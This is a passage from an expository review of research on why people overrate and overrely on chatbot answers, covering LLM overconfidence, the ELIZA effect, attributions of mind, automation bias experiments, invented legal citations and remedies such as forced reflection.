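Part of the problem may be that models overrate answers they have already given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same kind of answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Every model was more confident in answers presented as its own, and its calibration was generally worse for them. The paper recommends presenting an answer as the user's before asking the model how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues had similarly suggested that explanations are overconfident because,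 once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* reports on a study in which people adjusted their confidence after performing poorly, while chatbots often did not. A human adviser may start to sound less sure after several mistakes, but a chatbot's users may not get this warning.

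These studies mostly asked models to rate their confidence, rather than measuring how often a chatbot expresses doubt unprompted in an ordinary conversation, which is what the tenant would see. The way a model displays uncertainty also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people were more confident in their own answers than in the LLM's with every type of display, but the size of the difference varied.

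### Confidence that comes from the label

People attribute some confidence to AI regardless of what it writes. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments in which the AI didn't use language. In the first, 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The same procedure generated both sets of choices, with the same accuracy and speed, but people rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

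| Experiment | Task | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding a pattern (robot) | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | Finding a pattern (robot, machine-like speed) | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | Finding a pattern (algorithm, no picture of it) | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | Comparing countries' populations | 63.2 | 59.1 |

The third experiment is the best controlled because only the description differed. In all four experiments, participants also rated the AI as more competent and trustworthy. In a fifth, participants changed their choices more often after advice from an algorithm than from a person.

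In the sixth experiment, on recognising emotions in faces, participants did not see significantly more confidence in the AI than in the human overall. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see more confidence in AI when they expect it to be good at the task, and tested this in the seventh experiment. Participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still saw more confidence in the one that had started out better (58.9 versus 55.1).

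This shows that beliefs about accuracy can affect how confident a system seems, but not that they explain the whole effect of the label. A 25-point difference in accuracy produced a difference of less than 4 points in perceived confidence, while the label alone produced a difference of almost 9 points in the third experiment. Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see AI as confident probably also contributes.

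People can also reasonably expect an algorithm built for a task to do it better than a random person. But they are mistaken to keep judging the algorithm as more confident than a person after watching it perform no better. This effect shrank as people watched, but it didn't disappear.

Participants also saw more confidence in faster choices, and in the first experiment this effect was stronger for the robot. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs within seconds might therefore seem confident before the tenant has read them, even though an LLM can produce a wrong deadline as quickly as a right one.

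The AI label isn't always an advantage. In the German experiment on sunscreen, people trusted a human scientist more than a chatbot. Colombatto and Fleming compared AI with an anonymous participant with no such expertise. Public beliefs may also have changed since Colombatto and Fleming planned their first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old.

### Separating the label from the language

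Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments all knew that an LLM had written the answers, yet wording and length still changed how much they believed them, which the label can't explain. Colombatto and Fleming's results show that the label has an effect even when there is no language. But readers' general overconfidence in LLM answers could come from either the language or the label.

To separate the effect of the AI label from that of fluent writing, researchers could give everyone the same legal answers, half of them wrong. They would randomly assign each person to be told that either an AI or a human had written the answers, and to read fluent prose, clumsy prose with the same content, or only the bare answers. Each person would estimate the probability that each answer was right.

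If language is responsible, people should believe the fluent version more than the clumsy one, whoever they think wrote it. If the label is responsible, they should believe the AI more even when they see only "thirty days". Fluency might also matter less when the answer is labeled as AI, which would suggest people already know that good prose is weaker evidence from a machine. Comparing AUCs would show whether any of these changes helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

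Researchers would need to state the human author's level of expertise, since people expect different things from a housing lawyer and a stranger. They should also ask participants beforehand how accurate they expect each author to be. If those expectations explained most of the difference, telling the tenant how often the chatbot gets tenancy questions wrong would probably do more to correct overconfidence than making its prose plainer.

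## The ELIZA effect and the attribution of a mind

After a long conversation with a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord, a tenant may feel that the chatbot understands the problem, or even that it cares. Researchers call this tendency to attribute understanding or other human traits to a program because of how it converses the ELIZA effect. The name comes from ELIZA, a program written in the mid-1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Its replies often seemed apt, but the rules that produced them were simple enough for anyone to follow by hand.

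### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA's users typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a large computer. The program scanned each sentence for keywords (Weizenbaum, 1966). Each keyword had decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. Each decomposition rule had reassembly rules, which are templates for building a reply from those parts.

One of Weizenbaum's examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The keyword is "you", and one of its decomposition rules is

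`(0 YOU 0 ME)`

where 0 stands for any number of words. The rule therefore fits any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me". The matching reassembly rule is

`(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`

where 3 stands for the third part of the user's sentence.

| Part | What the user typed | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It seems that | Dropped |
| 2 | you | Becomes "I" |
| 3 | hate | Copied unchanged |
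| 4 | me | Becomes "you" |

ELIZA responds to "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". Its rules don't depend on what "hate" means, so they would also turn "It seems that you refrigerate me" into "What makes you think I refrigerate you".

ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains the keywords "I" and "everybody", and the program responds to "everybody" by asking who in particular the user is thinking of. The question seems perceptive because it reflects an insight of Weizenbaum's. He had noticed that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he ranked that keyword above "I". The largest set of keywords he had tried by 1966 contained about 50.

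If a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier. In the best-known printed conversation, a woman types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come. The program returned to her earlier sentence about "my boyfriend" because "bullies" matched no keyword, but a reader could take the reply for a therapist's insight. Every other reply in the conversation depends only on the line just before it, as Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, so any further continuity comes from the reader.

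These rules came from a script called DOCTOR, which imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, one who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. DOCTOR hardly ever made a claim that users could check, so they had few chances to catch an error. The tenant's chatbot can't avoid such claims, because it has to give a number of days.

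Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got the original program running again from a printout in Weizenbaum's archives. The restored program reproduces the published conversations almost exactly, so there is little doubt about what ELIZA did.

### What is known about ELIZA's users

The evidence about ELIZA's users is much weaker. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some had been "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. He didn't report how many there were, who they were or what he had told them beforehand.

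The most famous story appeared a year later. Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He presented this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding.

But we can't tell from the request what she believed. She may have felt that the program understood her. She may also have been typing something personal that she didn't want her boss to read, which would be a good reason to ask for privacy even if she had been writing in a diary.

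According to the same article, Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. If they stepped out of it, the replies quickly got worse. Someone who confided in ELIZA as if it were a therapist may just have been following his instructions.

Weizenbaum later described the reactions in much darker terms, writing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lists the reactions that shocked him: people wanted private conversations, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Only the last is plainly a mistake about what the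 program could do.

The secretary's story has also changed over the years. In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote that she asked to try the program, but in a recording on the podcast 99% Invisible he says he asked her to his office and sat her down at the keyboard. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* adds that she wanted to continue the conversation privately, a motive the 1967 article doesn't give. According to *Weizenbaum's secretary*, a page on a website about ELIZA's history, later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the printed conversation, and neither woman's name seems to be on record. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected that his story treats the secretary as stupid and overlooks her need for somewhere to put her feelings.

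These discrepancies are small, but the story is only one remark by one person, and nobody recorded what she meant by it. Weizenbaum had planned experiments to answer the question it raises. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret machines. In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum asked what people come to believe about a machine from talking to it when they know it is a machine. He also wondered how far one could degrade the replies before people stopped finding them credible. An outline of further experiments survives in his archives, but he never ran them. Psychiatric researchers in Boston did use ELIZA to study two-person conversation, and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how people made sense of its replies but never published that work.

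Meanwhile, other programmers wrote their own versions from the published description. One spread among universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and a hobbyist magazine printed another in 1977. Most people who have used "ELIZA" have therefore used a copy that plays the therapist. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that the original was a sophisticated platform and more than a pattern-matching therapist. That is a fair correction about the software, but the rules described above produced the conversations that made it famous.

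### Understanding, feeling and competence

In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into the words that computers string together. His example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive observer might take for gratitude. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, used it for the tendency to accept a computer's responses as more intelligent than they are. Hofstadter's definition is about attributing understanding to a computer, but his example is about attributing feeling, and Turkle's usage is closest to attributing competence.

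People can attribute feelings to a machine without attributing competence to it, or the reverse. A woman who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may be sure that it misses her when she is away and still check its sums with a calculator. A mathematician may rely on a model's proof, especially after a proof checker has accepted it, and think that the model has no more inner life than the checker. Saying that the ELIZA effect applies to both people, or to neither, would hide that they disagree about the machine's feelings and could easily agree about its competence.

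In the best-known recent case, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly in 2022 that LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, Lemoine knew he was talking to a program, which suggests that people can attribute a mind to a program even when they know what it is and work in the industry. But even if Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA's feelings, he didn't necessarily overestimate its ability to answer questions, because a system could be sentient or excellent at law without being both.

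In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and that keeping a conversation going is not enough. DOCTOR fails this test completely. A later version of ELIZA conversed in a similar way but passed a modest form of the test. Weizenbaum typed in some rules of geometry and the radius of a ball, then asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether it should treat the ball as a sphere and, when he agreed, gave an area of about 1,257.

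Hofstadter's phrase "than is warranted" also means that diagnosing an ELIZA effect, in this sense, requires first knowing how much the system understands. DOCTOR understood nothing. Some LLMs can now prove famous theorems, so it is no longer reasonable to say, as Shrager did in 2024, that LLMs are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" when a conversation takes a new direction or refers back to something earlier. A user who says that a leading chatbot understands calculus may be making no practical mistake. Whether the chatbot feels anything is much harder to settle, because feelings can't be tested the way mathematical ability can.

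Some apparent attributions of a mind may also be a kind of play. In *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle described people who tried to trick ELIZA into exposing itself, and many more who helped maintain the illusion by avoiding questions they knew would confuse it. Someone who says their companion chatbot is in a bad mood may believe it or may be playing along, and a questionnaire rating won't necessarily distinguish the two.

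### What people attribute when researchers ask

Decades after Weizenbaum's plans, researchers have begun to run controlled experiments on such beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The "companion" video suggested that LLMs could genuinely connect with people, the "machine" video explained how they predict the next word, and the "tool" video showed everyday uses. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far LLMs possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

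| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

All the groups credited LLMs with far more thinking than feeling. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research, including Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 work on whether people attribute consciousness to LLMs, found the same pattern. So laypeople generally already distinguish between thinking and feeling, a distinction that the term "ELIZA effect" blurs. Even with an average of 2 out of 7, a minority could be convinced that chatbots have feelings, and that minority may include many of the people whom companion chatbots affect most.

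The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, which suggests that viewers were not merely repeating what they had heard.

Nobody in this experiment talked to a chatbot. The higher ratings came from what people had heard about LLMs, so this isn't strictly an ELIZA effect. People who credit a chatbot with a mind may have got the idea partly from advertising, films or friends before using one. Any study that only asks users what they believe will mix these influences with the effect of the conversation.

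The machine video, which explained next-word prediction, did not detectably lower people's ratings of LLMs' mental capacities. Weizenbaum, by contrast, began his 1966 paper by remarking that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". One possible reason for the difference is that explaining ELIZA rules out more. A person who has learned ELIZA's rules can work out every reply and see that nothing else is going on. Learning that an LLM predicts words leaves open what abilities it has acquired to predict them well, so it is reasonable not to change one's mind very much.

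Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised attributions. For the ten capacities they measured both times, the average cognitive rating fell from 5.58 to 5.22, even though LLMs had become more capable in those months, while the emotional rating hardly changed. The researchers had changed how they screened participants, which may explain some of the drop. They suggest that people may also have become more familiar with the technology.

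### Whether a mind makes the answers more believable

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who had watched the companion video trusted LLMs' output less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7). One might expect the opposite, if people who credit a system with a mind trust its answers more. The group that saw no video fell in between, so it isn't clear whether the companion video lowered trust or the tool video raised it.

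The second experiment also measured behavior. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading responses from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the responses contradicted themselves. For example, one said it was possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said diving there was completely banned.

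People gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% of the time with no video. The other two groups were within about two points of these figures, and no difference was statistically significant. The margins of error were about ±5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it found no sign of a large one.

Contradictions mattered much more. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the inconsistent ones. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement with inconsistent responses fell to 57%. The video's explanation of next-word prediction didn't change what mental capacities people attributed to LLMs, but it seems to have made them a little more alert to faults in the text. That alertness doesn't protect them against a false response that is consistent and well written.

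Other experiments suggest that humanlike features do make people more accepting. In *Can you imagine?*, Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025) studied customer-service chatbots that gave false information. They drew on research into algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake. In their online experiment, customers who perceived the chatbot as more human were more satisfied, and false information reduced their satisfaction less.

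Customers can be satisfied with an agent without believing what it says. They can forgive a friendly agent for a wrong answer and still double-check the next one. But if they also overlook the error when judging the agent's reliability, a humanlike design weakens one of the few warnings that users get. Bernhard and colleagues recommend that companies make their LLM-based agents humanlike. This may be good advice for a company that wants satisfied customers, but their result doesn't show that the customers would be better informed.

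Dreyfuss and Raux's results for an AI with a name, Lalot's for a chatbot that remembered its users, and the link that Anderl and colleagues found between social presence and credibility all point the same way. These findings may not conflict with Chen and colleagues', because that experiment changed what people thought about LLMs in general, while Theta looked and wrote the same for everyone. The other studies mostly changed, or asked about, the particular system in front of the user. Perhaps a humanlike manner affects reliance directly, but a general opinion about the minds of LLMs does not. No experiment described here tested both at once.

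Trust probably also depends on which part of a mind people attribute to a chatbot. Believing that it reasons well is a sensible reason to trust its legal advice, if it does reason well, but believing that it feels sad is not. The companion video raised ratings for thinking and feeling by the same amount, so it can't show whether the two affect trust differently. A better experiment would present one system as clever but cold and another as warm but not very bright, then compare how often people accept their answers.

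### Machines taken for people, and people for machines

Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which Weizenbaum called "a striking form of Turing's test". In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. In a 2023 preprint, Jones and Bergen reported a version of the test in which ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but not better than GPT-4 or real people.

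Unlike ELIZA, GPT-3.5 could write essays and answer questions on thousands of subjects. Seeming human is therefore a very poor measure of capability. ELIZA's limitations may have helped it seem human, since short, evasive replies could come from a person who isn't trying very hard, whereas people expect a chatbot to answer every question thoroughly and courteously. If so, GPT-3.5 seemed less human because its answers were more polished. Developers can instruct newer models to write casually, which should remove this clue.

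Once readers associate polished prose with machines, they can also mistake a person for a program. The same error occurs in Turing's test, since a judge who takes the machine for the human also takes the human for the machine. Shrager quotes Turing's prediction that by about the year 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Under that prediction, the judge would mistake a person for a computer in at least three games out of ten.

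Outside such games, the tenant might receive a careful letter from a housing lawyer and decide that a chatbot wrote it. The lawyer could then lose some credibility, as the German experiment on sunscreen advice suggests. An anonymous stranger on a forum might even benefit from the same mistake, since Colombatto and Fleming's participants saw AI as more confident than people.

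## Automation bias and reliance without checking

Automation bias, the habit of letting a system's output replace one's own checking, produces errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that a deposit is due back within thirty days, and the tenant repeats this to the landlord without looking up the law. If the deadline is wrong, the tenant has made an error of commission, which means following an automated system when it is wrong. If the tenant also misses a penalty for landlords who pay late because the chatbot didn't mention it, that is an error of omission.

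### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is older than chatbots. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button each of the 100 times that a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

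Half of the students had a monitoring aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to flag six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The last figure in the third row is derived from the others by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
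|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid stayed silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. The aid still helped overall, because students with it made about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the rest. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about a fifth of events.

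Automation bias doesn't require fluent language, and it affects experienced people too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from an AI. They saw nothing else from the supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

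### Complacency and justified trust

Complacency means watching a system too little because one assumes all is well. It can lead to errors of both omission and commission, but it isn't the only cause. Some people look at the gauge and still make an error of commission, either because they decide to believe the aid anyway or because they don't take in what the gauge shows.

People can also show automation bias without overestimating the system. The students in Skitka's study relied too much on an aid whose instructions were right 94% of the time, even though they put the figure at about 82% on average. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, so their view of their own job may have mattered more than their view of the aid's accuracy.

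Whether trust is justified depends on what else a person could consult and how much effort that would take. The students had perfect instruments, so they were wrong to follow the aid when it contradicted the instruments, however reliable the aid was. Someone who has no better source and little time can reasonably follow a system that is right 94% of the time. They will sometimes be wrong through bad luck rather than bias. An experiment that only counts how often people accept wrong answers can't distinguish bad luck from bias.

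### What conversation could add

Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge. The tenant would have to find the right statute, make sure it is current and work out which exceptions apply. A chatbot makes it very easy to ask a question, but checking the answer is about as hard as it was before. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify.

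A wrong answer from a chatbot doesn't conflict with anything else on the screen. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. Chatbots also usually give reasons for their answers, and Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

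Conversation could plausibly make automation bias worse in these ways, but there is little evidence that it does. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language has this effect. The experiments on LLMs show that people accept wrong advice from chatbots, but people also accepted wrong advice from a cockpit aid.

### Wrong advice from chatbots

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

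Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. This is a large effect for people who had just been taught to be critical, and it was probably larger among those who read the bad advice, since only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

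That last figure comes from NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, which calls the problem a "fluency trap". The trial doesn't support that name, because both groups read fluent recommendations and the results can't show how much the fluency contributed. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people without AI. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could ask a chatbot, also based on GPT-4o, for help. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to give the correct answer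 and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

Shaw and Nave found that participants who consulted a chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether.

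The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so if the whole drop came from the puzzles where they consulted it, its advice lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points. On this rough estimate, only a third of the wrong answers people accepted replaced a right one.

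Relying on the chatbot could also help people. Its correct answers raised their accuracy by 25 points, and its wrong answers lowered it by 14. If people used every chatbot the same way, they would be more accurate with one than without as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

More worryingly, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% versus 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

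Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people did between reading an answer and accepting it, which neither of the studies above did. They logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked with GPT-4 on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted plausible falsehoods in GPT-4's replies and looked for those falsehoods in the finished work.

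People who let few of the falsehoods into their work tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who let more through often skipped the initial reading and copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it. A reader who doubts an ordinary document must look elsewhere, but a chatbot will answer the doubt in the same assured prose, so the user can feel they have checked the statement.

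These patterns are correlations, and the study encouraged participants to rely on the LLM. Liu and colleagues told them to use it, set time limits that made its help necessary, and warned that their pay might be cut if they didn't take the work seriously. Copying whole sections may have been a sensible response to those conditions.

### Failures and scores that users misjudge

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, used LLMs to label about 27,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. They use "fluency" to mean a user's skill with AI. The labels covered this skill and any failures, including "invisible" ones, where the conversation seems to end well but the answer is inadequate. Their main figures exclude two large batches of near-identical conversations.

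| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Conversations with an invisible failure (calculated) | 21% | 14% |

Skilled users had more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks, but novices missed a much larger share of theirs. It is less clear that novices had more unnoticed failures in total, because about a fifth of the skilled users' failures were only partly visible. If those are counted, 26% of skilled users' conversations had a failure that was at least partly invisible, compared with 21% of novices'.

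The labels also make some of this pattern inevitable. The LLM rated users as skilled partly because they questioned and refined the answers, and questioning an answer makes a failure visible in the transcript. A novice who noticed a mistake and left would look the same as one who had noticed nothing.

People can also misjudge how well they have done with AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 Americans 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and required them to use ChatGPT on each. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that participants scored about 13, roughly three points more than people who had previously taken the test without AI, but thought they had scored about 17. A second experiment, with 452 people, included a group working without AI and offered a bonus for estimating one's score correctly.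 AI users again scored higher than those without AI and again overestimated their scores.

The weakest performers overestimated themselves most when working without AI, but strong and weak performers overestimated themselves by similar amounts when using it. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. According to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often just pasted the question in and accepted the answer.

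Someone who lets ChatGPT answer every question and guesses a score of 17 is mostly judging ChatGPT. If participants did this, much of the four-point gap came from overrating an older model at this kind of logic, and the same guess might be about right, or even too low, for a current model. Dolan also describes participants being about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and a better model would help less with that weakness.

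People can also underestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. They did slightly better than they predicted, by 0.5 questions for those who had practised with AI and 0.9 for those who hadn't. However, they were predicting how they would do on a test, while the Aalto participants were judging work they had just done with ChatGPT.

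### Invented citations in court

The best-known examples of unchecked AI output outside the laboratory are court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the brief that got two lawyers fined in 2023 cited six. Courts in several jurisdictions have since penalised lawyers for similar filings. Blanchard and colleagues observe that the courts have treated these filings as failures by lawyers to meet their professional duty to check, not as excusable errors by a tool.

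Fluency is part of the explanation, because an invented citation looks exactly like a real one. But lawyers know they have to look up the cases they cite, and finding out whether a case exists takes only a few minutes. So the difficulty of checking doesn't explain much here, though it may excuse the tenant.

Workload could explain why lawyers skip even a quick check. Shaw and Nave tested a similar pressure by giving some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without a time limit. The limit made people worse at the puzzles, but there was no sign that it made them more willing to accept bad advice. A lawyer with forty citations and a deadline is in a different position, though, because checking one citation leaves less time for the others.

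Incentives seem to matter more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned money for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%, and they followed its correct answers slightly more often. Lawyers have far more at stake than these participants, but they don't get that feedback. A false citation causes no trouble until an opponent or a judge looks for the case, and if nobody does, the lawyer learns that skipping the check was harmless. Because the experiment offered money and feedback together, it can't show whether money alone would have worked.

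Habit may also have played a part. Legal databases return real cases, so lawyers used to them were in the habit of asking whether a case was relevant and had little reason to ask whether it existed. That could explain the first incidents, but it is a poor excuse for later ones, since the 2023 case had made the problem famous.

The sanctions alone are not enough to determine which explanation is best, because they cover only the errors that someone caught. They don't show how many lawyers used a chatbot and checked its work, or how often lawyers cited unread cases before chatbots. Fluency would be a more likely explanation if lawyers checked a bare list of case names from a chatbot more often than the same names in a polished paragraph.

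### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice they should take. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who coined the term "algorithm aversion", found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Ibrahim and colleagues list overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust after past errors among the causes.

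People develop this kind of aversion only when they notice the error. They may immediately lose trust in a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word but keep trusting it after it gives them a plausible but wrong deadline. The same person can therefore use a chatbot too little for tasks where its mistakes are obvious and rely on it too much where they are hard to notice.

Physicians in one study appeared to underuse an LLM. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether an LLM helped 50 physicians diagnose fictitious patients. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could use the LLM had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without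 it.

Some physicians may have shown algorithm aversion by rejecting good advice, but others may never have received good advice because they asked narrow questions or left out details the LLM needed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result for members of the public. People using an LLM identified medical conditions less often than the LLM did by itself, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

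Even Shaw and Nave's results show considerable underuse. When the chatbot had the correct answer, people with access to it still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, mostly because they hadn't asked it. Not asking was reasonable enough when the chatbot was wrong half the time. People would probably consult a better chatbot more often, but if they behaved the same way with one that was right 95% of the time, they would get only 69% of the puzzles right. They would miss far more puzzles by ignoring good answers than by accepting bad ones.

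### Making people think first

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tried this with another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference. Neither did training students that they must verify, or adding a second crew member who was also responsible for monitoring. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions, plausibly because a wrong instruction gives people something to question.

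General warnings don't seem to work much better with chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues review a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, since they improved both error-checking and reliance in another study.

Designers can also force people to think before they accept an answer, for example by making them decide first or wait before the answer appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with an AI that gave nutrition suggestions. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI only explained its suggestions, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Liu and colleagues add that forced reflection takes mental effort and can make people reject good advice. A company that wants satisfied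 users therefore has little reason to adopt these designs, especially if its chatbot is usually right.

Making people more engaged doesn't necessarily make them better judges of what they know. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that feedback on people's own thinking led them to delegate less to an LLM. But the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their scores, or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

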